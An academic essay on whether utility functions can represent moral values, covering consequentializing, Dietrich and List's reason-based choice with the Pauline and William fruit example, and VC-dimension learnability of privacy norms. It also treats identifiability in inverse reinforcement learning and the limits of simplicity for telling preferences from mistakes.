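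Portmore can answer that Ann's special responsibility for her own acts explains the ranking. Christopher Howard thinks this gives the wrong reason. In his example, gangsters will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. If you refuse because you ought to prefer outcomes in which you haven't killed anyone, your reason is about you, when it should be about the person you would be killing. Defenders of Portmore's approach reply that the potential victim is owed respect, so you ought to prefer not to use him as a mere means. The outcome in which you kill him therefore ranks lower, which makes killing him wrong. This explanation is consistent and starts with the victim, but the ranking is only a middle step, and someone who has only the ranking can't recover the step about the victim.

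Muñoz (2020) argues in *The Rejection of Consequentializing* that the rewriting also undermines Portmore's motive for it. Pushing one man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley saves five people, so its effects are better than those of doing nothing. To count the push as wrong, the rewriter must treat the killing as bad in itself. Muñoz thinks the idea that only outcomes matter is compelling because we think of acting as producing outcomes. But anyone who thinks killing is bad in itself has already given up that picture. There is then room for reasons based on what is already the case, such as a promise someone made or a right someone has. This is a serious problem for Portmore, but not for a modeler who never found the idea compelling and only wants the numbers.

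She should worry more about what Schroeder calls "better-but-wrong" acts. A doctor might secretly vaccinate children against their parents' wishes, and a donor might give slightly less to charity than she should. Many people would say that both act wrongly, but that only the doctor's act has better results than the permissible alternatives. A single ranking puts both acts just below the worst permissible one. Schroeder suggests that they might call for different punishment or forgiveness. Separate scores for good results and broken constraints would preserve this difference, which is lost in a single number.

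### Recording what matters and how

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, propose a form that keeps more of the explanation. They represent a theory by two things:

- *What matters*: a function N that lists the relevant properties in each context K.
- *How it matters*: a weighing relation that determines which sets of properties outweigh which others.

N(x, K) is the set of relevant properties that option x has in context K. Option x is permissible in K if N(x, K) outweighs or ties with N(y, K) for every option y available in K.

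Suppose the relevant properties for the dinner guest are "gets an apple" and "takes the last one". Getting an apple without taking the last one outweighs having neither property, which outweighs having both. When the basket holds one apple, taking it has both properties and taking nothing has neither, so she takes nothing. When it holds two, she can get an apple without taking the last one, so she takes one. A single weighing relation accounts for both choices, although no ranking of the original options does.

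The form also separates disagreements that look alike in a list of verdicts. Suppose every answer open to Ann involves her telling at least one lie, and two people both think her own lies are all that matters. One thinks fewer lies outweigh more, and so permits the answer with the fewest. The other thinks only a complete absence of lies outweighs anything, and so permits no answer. They agree about what matters but disagree about how it matters. Because the form allows a context with no permissible option, it can represent the dilemmas that a utility function can't.

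Context can change either the properties an option has or which properties matter. As Schwarz remarks, whether taking a biscuit is polite isn't an intrinsic property of the biscuit. Similarly, an apple is the last one only in relation to the basket, and being the last one matters at every basket. Poker is different because it changes what matters. A player who bluffs is trying to deceive the others, but at the poker table that doesn't count against her. A context-conditioned utility u(x, c) gives the bluff a higher number at the table than a lie elsewhere, and gives the last apple a lower number than one of two. It doesn't show that the first difference comes from what matters and the second from the facts.

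Dietrich and List admit that their form can become trivial. If "being option x in context K" counts as a property, some list of properties and weights will fit any set of verdicts. They want to exclude such properties, which raises the same difficulty as deciding which differences justify splitting an option. The verdicts also don't determine the properties and weights, because different reasons can support the same verdicts, so someone has to supply the reasons before they can be written in this form. Dietrich and List compare this to rival scientific theories that predict the same observations.

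Edelman and colleagues object that preferences leave no place for the thought that honesty matters because it enables trust, and Dietrich and List's form only partly fixes this. A modeler using the form could list honesty as relevant, or trust, or both. If she lists only honesty, the model leaves out trust, and if she lists only trust, a lie that leaves trust intact is no worse than the truth. If she lists both, they count as two separate considerations. None of these options records that honesty matters because of trust. The same problem affects other links that Edelman and colleagues mention, such as family mattering as part of a flourishing life, or integrity requiring both honesty and courage.

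A utility function can imitate such a link. The modeler includes in each situation's description whether honesty would support trust there, and assigns value to honesty only where it would. The "because" then shows up as a pattern in the utilities, but this requires the larger descriptions that Edelman and colleagues complain about.

They think the omission matters most in disputes between groups. One group might defend free speech because it helps people find the truth, while another wants limits on harmful speech to protect people's dignity and safety. A system that records only their preferences contains two opposite rankings, as if the groups differed only in taste. If it also recorded their reasons, each side could at least ask whether the other's policy does what its supporters expect.

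### Utility as a summary

A defender of utility functions can grant nearly all of this. On the summary-only reading, a utility function is a compact record of verdicts and isn't meant to explain them, just as a map of a coastline isn't meant to explain erosion. If the reasons are useful, someone can write them down and keep them beside the numbers. Colyvan, Cox and Steele take this position. They concede that their models of duty and virtue "either misrepresent or make opaque" the justifications people would give, but they wanted the models for working out what to do.

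It is a good answer to the complaint that utility functions leave out reasons, but some philosophers have claimed more for them. Portmore holds that the ranking of outcomes makes acts right or wrong, and Dreier holds that nothing in a moral theory matters except its verdicts.

Reasons kept beside the numbers may also go unused. Schroeder's example is the disability-adjusted life year, a measure that health economists use to compare the benefits of treatments. In 1996 Christopher Murray, who helped design it, cited much evidence that people care about how health is distributed as well as the total, but he left distribution out because the evidence conflicted and the basis for such concerns was contentious. Schroeder thinks the measure's form was partly responsible, because the simplest sum ignores distribution. Ignoring it therefore became the default, and anyone who wanted to include it had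 to justify doing so. This is only one example, and Murray might have made the same decision with another kind of measure. But Schroeder adds that officials often rely on such figures without fully appreciating what they omit.

### Two people who have always agreed

The summary-only reading has a more basic problem when people reach the same verdicts for different reasons. Nora values honesty because it enables trust. Mia values it because deceiving people without their consent is disrespectful. Every lie they have discussed damaged trust and deceived someone who hadn't agreed to it, so both women condemned them all. A utility function that gives 1 to telling the truth and 0 to lying fits all their verdicts.

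Two new cases divide them:

| Case | Damages trust? | Deceives without consent? | Nora | Mia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lies they have discussed | Yes | Yes | Wrong | Wrong |
| A comforting lie to a dying stranger that nobody will discover | No | Yes | Fine | Wrong |
| Fake scam emails from an employer to staff who agreed to be tested, which make them trust company email less | Yes | No | Wrong | Fine |

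The shared utility function will be wrong about either Nora or Mia in the case of the dying stranger, and the same is true of the emails. A note beside the numbers saying that Nora's reason is trust and Mia's is consent would help, but only if someone used it to work out the new entries. The note would then represent their values, and the numbers would be derived from it.

The defender can move the note inside the function by making a lie lose t points if it damages trust and d points if it deceives without consent. Nora's function has t = 1 and d = 0, and Mia's has t = 0 and d = 1. This is still a utility function, and it records what matters to each of them. But every lie in their past did both, so each loses t + d points, and any weights with a positive sum fit their verdicts equally well, including t = d = 0.5. The modeler has to learn the weights another way, such as by asking Nora and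 Mia why they reached those verdicts.

Their reasons also determine how they would change their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two people who both think an act is right if and only if it maximizes pleasure, one because God wills it and the other because such acts have the best outcomes. If the believer became convinced that God wills people to torture children for fun, she would have to accept that doing so is right, while the other would not. Similarly, if Nora came to believe that small flattering lies strengthen trust between friends, she would have to reconsider her view of all such lies. The same belief would give Mia no reason to reconsider any of them. The function that gives 1 to truth and 0 to lies does not show which entries depend on that belief.

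Dreier's claim is about theories that agree in every possible case, but Nora and Mia agree only in the cases they have discussed. If their verdicts would match in all circumstances, whatever they learned about the facts, a system that only had to choose acts for them could ignore their reasons without losing anything. A list of past verdicts cannot establish that their verdicts would always match.

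## Learning the utility function from choices

Learning a value from choices requires a model that connects past verdicts to new cases. Suppose a hospital wants software to judge when its staff may pass on personal information. The norm depends on five features: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. If each feature has ten options, there are 100,000 contexts. Let withholding have utility 0 in every context, and let sharing have positive utility where the norm permits it and negative utility where it doesn't.

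The hospital has verdicts for 1,000 contexts. A lookup table can store all of them, but its other 99,000 entries remain open. There are 2⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill those entries with "share" or "withhold", and each fits the hospital's verdicts. Under some of them, the software sends every unlisted medical record to advertisers. If the software fills the open entries by tossing a coin for each, it will be right in about 50.5% of all contexts.

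Another model gives each value of each feature a weight, such as +2 for a doctor as recipient or −3 for an advertiser. The utility of sharing is the sum of the five weights that apply plus a constant. The model has 50 weights and one constant, but the modeler can fix one weight per feature at 0, because raising all ten weights of a feature by 1 and lowering the constant by 1 leaves every utility unchanged. That leaves 5 × 9 + 1 = 46 parameters. Each verdict is evidence about many contexts, because the weight for "doctor" is the same in all 10,000 contexts where a doctor receives the information.

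### How many examples a model needs

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures a model's flexibility as the size of the largest set of cases on which it can fit every possible pattern of yes-or-no verdicts. For the lookup table, it is 100,000. For the additive model, it can't exceed the number of parameters, 46, and it reaches that limit on a set made up of any context and the 45 others that differ from it in exactly one feature. The constant can fit the verdict in the first context. Each remaining weight then appears in only one of the other 45 contexts, so it can fit either verdict there.

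On other sets, the additive model fails much sooner. Suppose staff may send medical information to a doctor and financial information to a bank, but not the other way around. If the other three features stay fixed, the utilities of sharing satisfy

u(doctor, medical) + u(bank, financial) = u(doctor, financial) + u(bank, medical)

because both sides add up the same weights. The norm requires the left side to be positive and the right side to be negative. The additive model must therefore get at least one of these four verdicts wrong, however many examples it sees. The same arithmetic prevented a step-by-step reward from making the dinner guest take exactly one apple.

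*On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (Basu and Echenique, 2020) explains the VC dimension through Alice, a theorist who designs an experiment to support her theory, and Bob, a skeptical editor. Bob worries that Alice has picked questions for which her theory could explain any answers. The VC dimension is the largest number of questions for which his worry can be justified. If Alice defended the additive model with the 46 contexts above, her experiment could not have refuted it, whereas for any set of 47 contexts, some pattern of verdicts would.

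The VC dimension also determines how many examples a learner needs. Let ε be the share of new cases the learner may get wrong, and δ the chance of doing worse than that. The number of random examples needed is of the order of

(VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For at most 5% errors with 95% confidence, this gives (46 + 3)/0.05 = 980 examples for the additive model and about two million for the lookup table. The lookup table needs more examples than there are contexts because random examples repeat and the formula allows for the worst mix of common and rare contexts. The formula also omits a constant factor, so the ratio of about 2,000 to 1 is more informative than either number. The guarantee applies only to new cases from the same source as the examples, and only if the model can express the person's norm.

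The modeler can repair the additive model by adding weights for combinations of features. If she adds them for every combination of up to a given number of features, the VC dimension again equals the number of parameters:

| Largest combination with its own weight | Parameters |
|---|---|
| One feature | 46 |
| Two features | 856 |
| Three features | 8,146 |
| Four features | 40,951 |
| Five features | 100,000 |

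The last row is the lookup table. Weights for all pairs can express the norm about doctors and banks, but learning them takes about 17,000 examples. A modeler who knows enough about privacy to see that the only pair that matters is recipient and kind of information needs just 81 extra weights. Her model has 127 parameters and needs about 2,600 examples, more than 14,000 fewer.

Basu and Echenique apply the VC dimension to theories of choice under uncertainty, where a bet pays a different amount in each possible state of the world. They assume the chooser values money in proportion to its amount. Expected utility theory then has a VC dimension equal to the number of states, so with ten states, 11 choices can be enough to refute it. Expected utility theory can't accommodate choices like those in Ellsberg's urn puzzle, but two more flexible theories can. Choquet expected utility, in which a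 person's degrees of belief needn't add up as probabilities do, has a VC dimension above 250 with ten states and above 180,000 with twenty. In max–min expected utility, the person judges each bet by whichever of several probability distributions is worst for it. With three or more states, this theory has an infinite VC dimension, so an analyst can fit it to any number of choices and still predict the next one badly. Restricting the distributions it may use can make it learnable.

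Ordinary utility functions aren't learnable without restrictions either. If every question offers two options that appear in no other question, any set of answers fits some ranking. Basu and Echenique use this to show that the theory of complete and transitive preferences over an unlimited number of options has an infinite VC dimension. The same problem arises when utility may depend freely on context, because sharing in one context and sharing in another count as separate options. The lookup table is learnable in principle with 100,000 contexts, but not with an unlimited number.

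They also warn against judging a model by its number of parameters, since some models with a single parameter have an infinite VC dimension. In a textbook example, each case is assigned a number x, and the model answers "yes" whenever sin(θx) is positive. If the numbers are suitably chosen, then for any pattern of answers there is a value of θ that produces it.

### Different utility functions behind the same choices

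A learner who predicts every choice correctly may still not know the utility function behind them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. Her utility function could give an apple more than an orange, but a function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to any other explains her shopping equally well. If the shop has only four apples left, the first function suggests that she will want them, while the second gives 0 to everything she can buy and so predicts nothing.

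The shopper's utility function is not identifiable, meaning that more than one function fits the available data. This problem is central to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that someone's observed behavior maximizes. Ng and Russell found that a large set of reward functions usually qualifies, which they called degeneracy. In the extreme case, the reward is the same for every act, so all behavior maximizes it.

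They suggested picking the reward function under which the person's behavior beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the constant reward, under which all behavior scores the same, but not the lookup table. If the modeler may choose any reward between 0 and 1 for each act in each context, and the acts have no later effects, the margin is widest when every chosen act gets 1 and every other act gets 0.

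In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) work out how much of a person's reward function remains undetermined when the observer knows her behavior perfectly. They assume that people choose better acts more often but not always, so the observer can infer the strength of a preference from how often a person chooses each act. If a hospital clerk shares information 90% of the time in some context, and her choice has no later effects, sharing is worth ln 9 ≈ 2.2 more to her than withholding, in units set by how noisy her choices are. With n situations and k acts in each, the reward function has n × k numbers. The choice frequencies provide only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because they add up to 1 in each situation, so n numbers remain undetermined.

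In the hospital example, there are 200,000 rewards and 100,000 known frequencies, which leaves 100,000 free numbers, one for each context. The dinner guest's utilities had two free numbers per context, a zero and a unit. Assuming that choices are equally noisy in every context fixes the unit but leaves the zero free.

When acts do have later effects, Cao and colleagues show that the rewards which fit are exactly those of the form

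f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the situations that may follow)

Here π(a|s) is how often the person chooses act a in situation s, λ is the amount of noise, and γ is the weight on the future. The function v can be anything, and behavior can't reveal it. For example, suppose the clerk gets 5 extra points whenever she opens a file and loses 5 whenever she closes it. If later points count as much as earlier ones, her total for any task that begins and ends with the file closed stays the same, so she has no reason to act differently.

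Recent work supports this result. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states it as the limit on what anyone can recover from expert behavior without further structure. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to situations and acts that vary continuously, where the rewards for events that never occur are also unconstrained. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys work by economists and AI researchers and lists identification among the basic problems both fields still face.

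### When the ambiguity matters

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) counts ambiguity as harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. The free zero in each of the hospital's contexts meets this condition if the software only has to choose between sharing and withholding within that context. The paper finds that the ambiguity left by most kinds of data is harmless if the aim is to find the best behavior in the environment that produced the data.

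Comparisons without noise reveal only the order of a person's preferences. If someone always prefers sending a record to a doctor over an insurer, and to an insurer over an advertiser, her answers don't show how strong each preference is. A system needs to know that when it is unsure where a record will end up. Noisy answers can reveal it. Under the usual model of noise, a person who prefers one option 73% of the time values it 1 unit more than the other, and one who prefers it 88% of the time values it 2 units more. But Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data, and real people rarely follow the assumed form exactly.

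A change of environment makes the ambiguity more serious. Suppose an email reaches the right person 90% of the time and leaks to a stranger 10% of the time, and that the learner knows the average reward for sending it is 0.8. All three rewards below give that average:

| Reward if it arrives | Reward if it leaks | Average with 10% leaks | Average with 50% leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0 |
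| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 2 |

The data don't show whether a leak is bad, irrelevant or excellent. If the hospital moves to a system where half the emails leak, the three functions assign different values to sending one. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new environment's probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward function can fit the old data and still have any average reward under the new probabilities. The proof requires rewards that depend on the result of an act. If rewards depend only on the situation and the act, this particular ambiguity disappears, but then the function can't assign different rewards to a leak and a safe arrival.

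A main reason to infer preferences instead of copying behavior is to predict what people will do after a change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. The tax has varied too little for anyone to learn the effects of a lower one directly from past behavior. Economists therefore estimated car buyers' preferences and used them to calculate how they would respond to a tax cut.

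Cao and colleagues show that an observer can recover the rewards, except for one overall constant, by watching behavior under two different weights on the future or in two sufficiently different environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition under which observing two experts in different environments is enough. For example, if a clerk shares records only where sharing leads to a promotion, we can infer that she cares about the promotion and not about sharing.

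But these results require the reward function to be the same in both environments. If utility may depend on context, each environment can have its own function, and behavior in the second provides no information about the function in the first. The clerk might value sharing for its own sake in hospitals that offer promotions and dislike it elsewhere. To use behavior in the second environment as evidence, the modeler has to rule out such differences in advance.

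### Preferring simple utility functions

A defender of utility functions can answer that learners should prefer simple functions among those that fit. A taste for apples explains the shopper's choices more naturally than a utility of 1 for one exact sequence, and a short privacy rule is more plausible than 100,000 unrelated entries.

This answer is strong when the aim is to predict verdicts. Suppose the modeler fixes a language for writing privacy rules before she looks at the data. A rule of 100 letters takes 500 bits at five bits a letter, so there are fewer than 2⁵⁰¹ rules of that length or shorter. If a rule is wrong in more than 5% of cases, its chance of fitting 7,000 random examples is below 0.95⁷⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵⁶. Even with 2⁵⁰¹ rules, the chance that at least one rule this inaccurate fits all the examples is less than 1 in 100,000. So if the hospital's norm has a description of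 100 letters, the learner can pick any rule of that length that fits 7,000 examples and be almost certain that it is wrong in at most 5% of cases. Unlike the additive model, this method works for the norm about doctors and banks, and it needs far fewer examples than the lookup table.

The length of a rule depends heavily on the language, though. If the language has a word for "confidential", the norm may fit in a line, but without one it may have to list hundreds of combinations. The constant that bounds the difference in a rule's length between two languages can be arbitrarily large. A modeler who includes "confidential" because privacy norms often depend on it has used her understanding of privacy before the learning starts.

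The same is true of more specific forms of simplicity. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) study rewards that may change over time, so time is the context. Infinitely many such rewards fit any behavior. They think recovering an arbitrary one is pointless, so they look for the one that changes least often. Their algorithm works backward from the last step, extends a single reward function over as many steps as it can explain, and starts a new one only when it has to. They prove that this gives the fewest possible changes. If a clerk became stricter in March, the algorithm might find one change, perhaps due to a new regulation, whereas a lookup table would allow her values to change daily. A second method looks for rewards built from as few features as possible.

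In experiments on small grid worlds, the recovered rewards were easier to interpret and transferred better than those from existing methods. This is evidence for the assumption in tasks where rewards rarely change. If a clerk's standards varied from day to day, the method would still return the function that fits her behavior with the fewest changes.

### Telling values from mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) established a well-known limit on using simplicity to infer what people want. People make mistakes, so their behavior depends both on what they want and on how well they pursue it. Mindermann and Armstrong represent a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns any reward function into behavior and includes all her biases. The task is to infer both the reward function and the planner from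 her behavior.

Imagine a receptionist who reads out test results to any caller who sounds confident. At least four accounts fit everything she does:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To keep results private | Sensibly, but she gives in to confident callers |
| To do exactly what she does in each situation | She always picks the act she wants most |
| To avoid exactly what she does in each situation | She always picks the act she wants least |
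| Nothing in particular | She would behave this way whatever she wanted |

The first account is what most people would believe. The second gives a reward of 1 to each act she chooses and 0 to every other act, as in the indexing construction. The third reverses both her rewards and her way of choosing. The fourth gives every act a reward of 0.

Mindermann and Armstrong measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces its reward function and planner. They prove that the last three accounts are close to the simplest possible in any language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Any program for a correct account must contain enough information to generate the receptionist's behavior, and constructing those three from the behavior takes little extra code. They also prove that reversing both the reward and the planner of any account hardly changes the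 program's length. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a receptionist who wants privacy and sometimes fails from one who wants leaks and fails in exactly the opposite way.

They argue, but don't prove, that the sensible account is considerably longer than the simplest ones. It has to specify how strongly each bias affects the receptionist in each situation, and people's judgments about what counts as a bias vary with their culture and even with the order of the questions. They also use this variation to argue against simply asking her what she values.

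The result concerns a different problem from predicting verdicts. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the system can already predict perfectly what the person will do in every situation. All four accounts imply the same behavior, so none predicts it better than another. A short rule can still be the best way to predict the hospital's next verdict, even if nobody knows which verdicts are mistakes. But a system can't use simplicity to decide when to depart from the receptionist's behavior for her own sake. A helpful system would screen her calls if the first account is right, but put them through if the second is. The loss from acting on the wrong reward function may be severe. For any policy the system adopts, some reward function that fits her behavior makes the loss at least half the largest loss possible.

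More observation won't fix this, since the system has nothing left to observe. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that it needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must share some assumptions of this kind.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose one, called resource rationality. It assumes that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention, and it explains many biases as a result of saving effort. A modeler can apply this by favoring explanations in which the person thinks for a plausible length of time and holds a plausible amount in memory. The modeler then gives more weight to decisions that took longer. If the receptionist reads out results without checking the caller's identity when five people are waiting, but checks it when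 the desk is quiet, the modeler can infer that she values privacy and gives in for lack of time. If she skips the check on quiet days too, the modeler should doubt that she values privacy.

This assumption counts against the idea that the receptionist always picks what she wants least, because she would be spending effort to do badly. It also counts against a mental list of 100,000 separate privacy judgments, which nobody could remember. It gives less reason to reject the second account in the table. Someone who wants to do exactly what she does is perfectly rational and needs little thought, so the modeler must also assume something about what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues claim only that resource rationality "may" avoid the problem.

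A context-dependent utility function makes this harder. If the modeler lets the utility of privacy depend on how busy the desk is, the receptionist's behavior fits a value that matters less when people are waiting, and she has made no mistake on busy days. To call her behavior a mistake, the modeler must decide that a queue affects how well she protects privacy, not how much privacy matters. In an emergency department, the modeler might reasonably decide the opposite, because a patient who has to wait may die.

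### Whether rival representations do better

In each of these cases, an added assumption makes the learning possible: that features count separately, that the norm can be stated briefly in a given language, that rewards rarely change, or that people use their time sensibly. Calling the result a utility function doesn't help the learner. A critic might conclude that we should represent values differently, for instance as rules.

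Rules have the same problem. Suppose the hospital's norm is a checklist that names the permitted values of each of the five features and allows sharing only if every feature has a permitted value. There are 2⁵⁰ such checklists, and by the same calculation as for short rules, about 750 examples are enough to be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 5%. One checklist can't express the norm about doctors and banks, but two can, if staff may share whenever either permits it. Learning two checklists to the same standard takes about 1,450 examples. With no limit on the number of checklists, each can cover a single context, and the rulebook is a lookup table with a VC dimension of 100,000.

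The norm restricted to two checklists can also be written as a utility function, which assigns sharing a utility of 1 where one of the checklists permits it and −1 elsewhere. Learning this function takes the same 1,450 examples as learning the rules, because the same patterns of verdicts are possible under both. The restriction to two checklists is what makes the norm learnable in either notation.

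Identifiability is no easier for models with several objectives. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) allows four answers to a comparison instead of two, but it still has to determine which rewards would produce the same answers, and then which guarantees hold despite the ambiguity.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that every representation of preferences must trade off expressiveness against structure and ease of computation. They also grant that utility functions are usually compact in practice, but they disagree with the defender about where the structure should come from. They doubt that decisions alone contain enough information about concepts such as helpfulness, and suggest drawing on language models, which have learned from human writing how people use such words.

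## Extending the value to contexts not yet seen

Someone who has seen the dinner guest leave the last apple can guess what she will do with the last pear. A utility function over apples can't be used to predict this because it assigns no number to pears. A ranking of options predicts a choice from a new menu only if it already ranks everything on that menu. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, avoid this problem by ranking properties instead of options, which lets them explain a person's choices and predict new ones. Their later representation of moral theories, which records what matters and how it matters, uses the same idea.

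### Choosing by properties

The modeler first lists the properties that might matter. An option property, such as being big, belongs to a fruit in every context. A relational property, such as being the last apple in the basket, depends on what else is there. A context property, such as the presence of chocolate, belongs to the situation as a whole. A salience function then selects from the list the properties that matter to the person in each context. A single ranking of bundles of properties, used in all contexts, represents how those properties matter. The person chooses an option whose bundle of salient properties ranks highest.

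The one rule for the salience function is that if two contexts have the same context properties, the same properties must be salient in both. So a modeler can't say that someone cares about manners at one dinner but not at another unless the list includes a context property that only one of the dinners has.

Redescription would instead treat the bundles as the options from the start. Dietrich and List give three objections to this:

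- The modeler doesn't know in advance which properties a person will care about, and can infer them at most after watching her choose.
- The same person may see the same option through different properties in different contexts, so the modeler can observe the option but not the bundle.
- A piece of cake can be the largest on one plate and the second-largest on another. Treating it as two pieces hides the sense in which it is the same piece.

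These objections don't show that redescription gets any choice wrong. Dietrich and List note that one can read their model as either fixed preferences over options that look different in different contexts or changing preferences over fixed options. A label such as "y at the one-apple basket" partly answers the third objection, because it still names y. The first objection is harder to answer, because a modeler with several guesses about what a guest cares about can test them against each other only if her description of the menu doesn't presuppose one of them.

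### Pauline and William

In Dietrich and List's main example, guests choose from a basket of apples, bananas and chocolate-covered pears, which can be big, medium or small. Polite Pauline avoids taking the last fruit of its kind, and otherwise takes the biggest she can. Weak-willed William does the same unless the basket contains chocolate-covered fruit, whose smell makes him forget his manners and take the biggest fruit. The five properties listed are big, medium, small, "polite" (not the last fruit of its kind) and "chocolate-offering".

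With two copies of each fruit in each size there are 18 fruits, which can make up 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 different baskets. But if Pauline cares only about size and politeness, she sees every fruit as one of six bundles. Without ties, there are 720 ways to rank six bundles, and five baskets of apples and bananas are enough to identify hers:

| Basket | Pauline takes | What her choice shows |
|---|---|---|
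| Big apple, medium apple | The big apple | Big and polite beats medium and polite |
| Medium apple, small apple | The medium apple | Medium and polite beats small and polite |
| Two small apples, big banana | A small apple | Small and polite beats big |
| Medium apple, big banana | The banana | Big beats medium |
| Small apple, medium banana | The banana | Medium beats small |

No ranking of the fruits themselves fits these choices, because the second, third and fourth choices put a medium apple above a small apple, a small apple above a big banana, and a big banana above a medium apple. A utility function over the properties does fit, such as one that gives a fruit 3 points if it isn't the last of its kind, plus 2 if it is big or 1 if it is medium. This function also predicts her choice from each of the other 262,138 baskets, including those with pears.

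Dietrich and List distinguish predictions by how much they assume. Their cautious method predicts a choice only when the new basket offers exactly the same bundles of listed properties as one already observed. That covers 294 baskets, all without chocolate. Their courageous method ignores differences between contexts that haven't so far affected what the person cares about. Pauline's concerns didn't appear to vary across the five observed baskets, so this method covers 3,600 baskets, including some with chocolate. To cover all 262,143, the modeler must also apply the ranking to new combinations of bundles, which Dietrich and List mention as the most general version.

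The cautious predictions are correct if the listed properties can explain all the person's choices, observed or not. The courageous predictions also require that the explanation of the observed choices holds for the unobserved ones, and that no context property starts to change what she cares about outside the observed baskets. William violates this last condition. None of the five observed baskets contains chocolate, so he chooses as Pauline does, and the modeler will predict that he has her manners everywhere. The prediction is right for the 4,095 baskets without chocolate. In 24,606 of the 258,048 baskets with chocolate, William would accept a fruit that Pauline refuses.

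Pauline and William choose differently when a sixth basket holds two small apples, a big banana and a small chocolate-covered pear. Pauline takes an apple and William takes the banana. The modeler can explain William's choice by making politeness no longer salient when the basket contains chocolate. This doesn't require a new ranking, because the last two rows of the table already rank the sizes without politeness. Since "chocolate-offering" is the only context property on the list, the same explanation covers every other basket with chocolate.

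### What the list contributes

If the modeler had left "chocolate-offering" off the list, no explanation would fit William's six choices. All the baskets would have the same context properties, so the same properties would have to be salient in all of them. William would then have to rank "small and polite" above "big" to take an apple from the third basket, and below it to take the banana from the sixth. The modeler would learn from the sixth basket that something was missing from the list, but not what it was.

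A wrong list can also fit the choices perfectly. Suppose a third guest, Petra, takes fruit from whichever kind is most plentiful, and chooses by size if kinds are tied. Her list has "from the most plentiful kind" where Pauline's has "polite", but she makes the same choices as Pauline from all five baskets. If a basket holds two big apples, a medium banana and two small bananas, though, Pauline takes a big apple and Petra takes the medium banana. The five choices support both predictions equally well, so the prediction depends on which list is used.

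The list of properties also supplies far more of the information than Pauline's choices do. Recording an arbitrary pick from each of the 262,143 baskets would take over 800,000 bits. Recording one of 720 rankings takes fewer than ten, and her choices have to supply only those. A list with a separate property for each combination of fruit and basket would again be a lookup table.

Dietrich and List suggest choosing among explanations by looking for properties that make an observable difference to choices, by asking the person or measuring physiological responses, and by preferring explanations with few salient properties that stay the same across contexts. Keeping the number of properties small can conflict with keeping them the same across contexts. Dietrich and List prove that any explanation can be rewritten so that the same properties are salient in every context, but this usually requires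 more properties. For example, we can say that William always cares about size, politeness and chocolate, but that his ranking ignores politeness whenever chocolate is present. This explanation predicts the same choices and has the same utility function, which gives 3 points for politeness only if there is no chocolate.

As with the receptionist who skips checks when people are waiting, the modeler has to decide whether William values good manners but fails to live up to them near chocolate, or whether the value itself has an exception for chocolate. Asking him may not settle this. Dietrich and List suspect that people know what they care about better than they know which features of a situation changed that, so William might sincerely report that he values manners without knowing that chocolate affects him.

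### Whether thick concepts have properties to list

In Dietrich and List's example, anyone can check whether a choice is polite by counting fruit. But politeness also covers interruptions, late replies and comments on a bad haircut, and it isn't obvious that a list of checkable properties could cover all of these. The philosopher Philippa Foot offered a short list in 1958, when she argued that anyone who accepts that an act causes offense by indicating lack of respect must also accept that it is rude. A modeler who uses these properties still has to work out which acts indicate lack of respect, and that varies from place to place about as much as rudeness does.

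McDowell's argument, published in 1981, implies that no neutral list will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on thick concepts reconstructs it in three steps:

1. If a neutral description covered exactly the acts that a concept applies to, someone could learn to apply the concept without understanding its evaluative point.
2. Nobody can anticipate how people will apply the concept without understanding its evaluative point.
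3. So there is no such description.

To support the second step, McDowell imagines an outsider to a community with its own conception of some virtue. The outsider hears which acts the members praise but can't see what they admire in them. He may memorize the list, but he won't know how to continue it. Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* that McDowell was drawing on Wittgenstein's discussion of following a rule. One of Wittgenstein's points was that a finite run of examples can be continued in many ways, as the five baskets can be continued in Pauline's way or Petra's. The resulting thesis, which philosophers call "shapelessness," is that the acts a value term applies to have no similarity that someone could recognize without using evaluative concepts.

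An anthropologist who understands a community's idea of chastity without accepting it isn't a counterexample, because she has imaginatively entered into its outlook. The first step is easier to doubt. The encyclopedia points out that a neutral description might match a concept without being part of its meaning, as "H₂O" matches "water", a word people used for centuries before anyone knew what water was made of. McDowell's defenders have to explain why an outsider couldn't learn to apply the concept from such a description.

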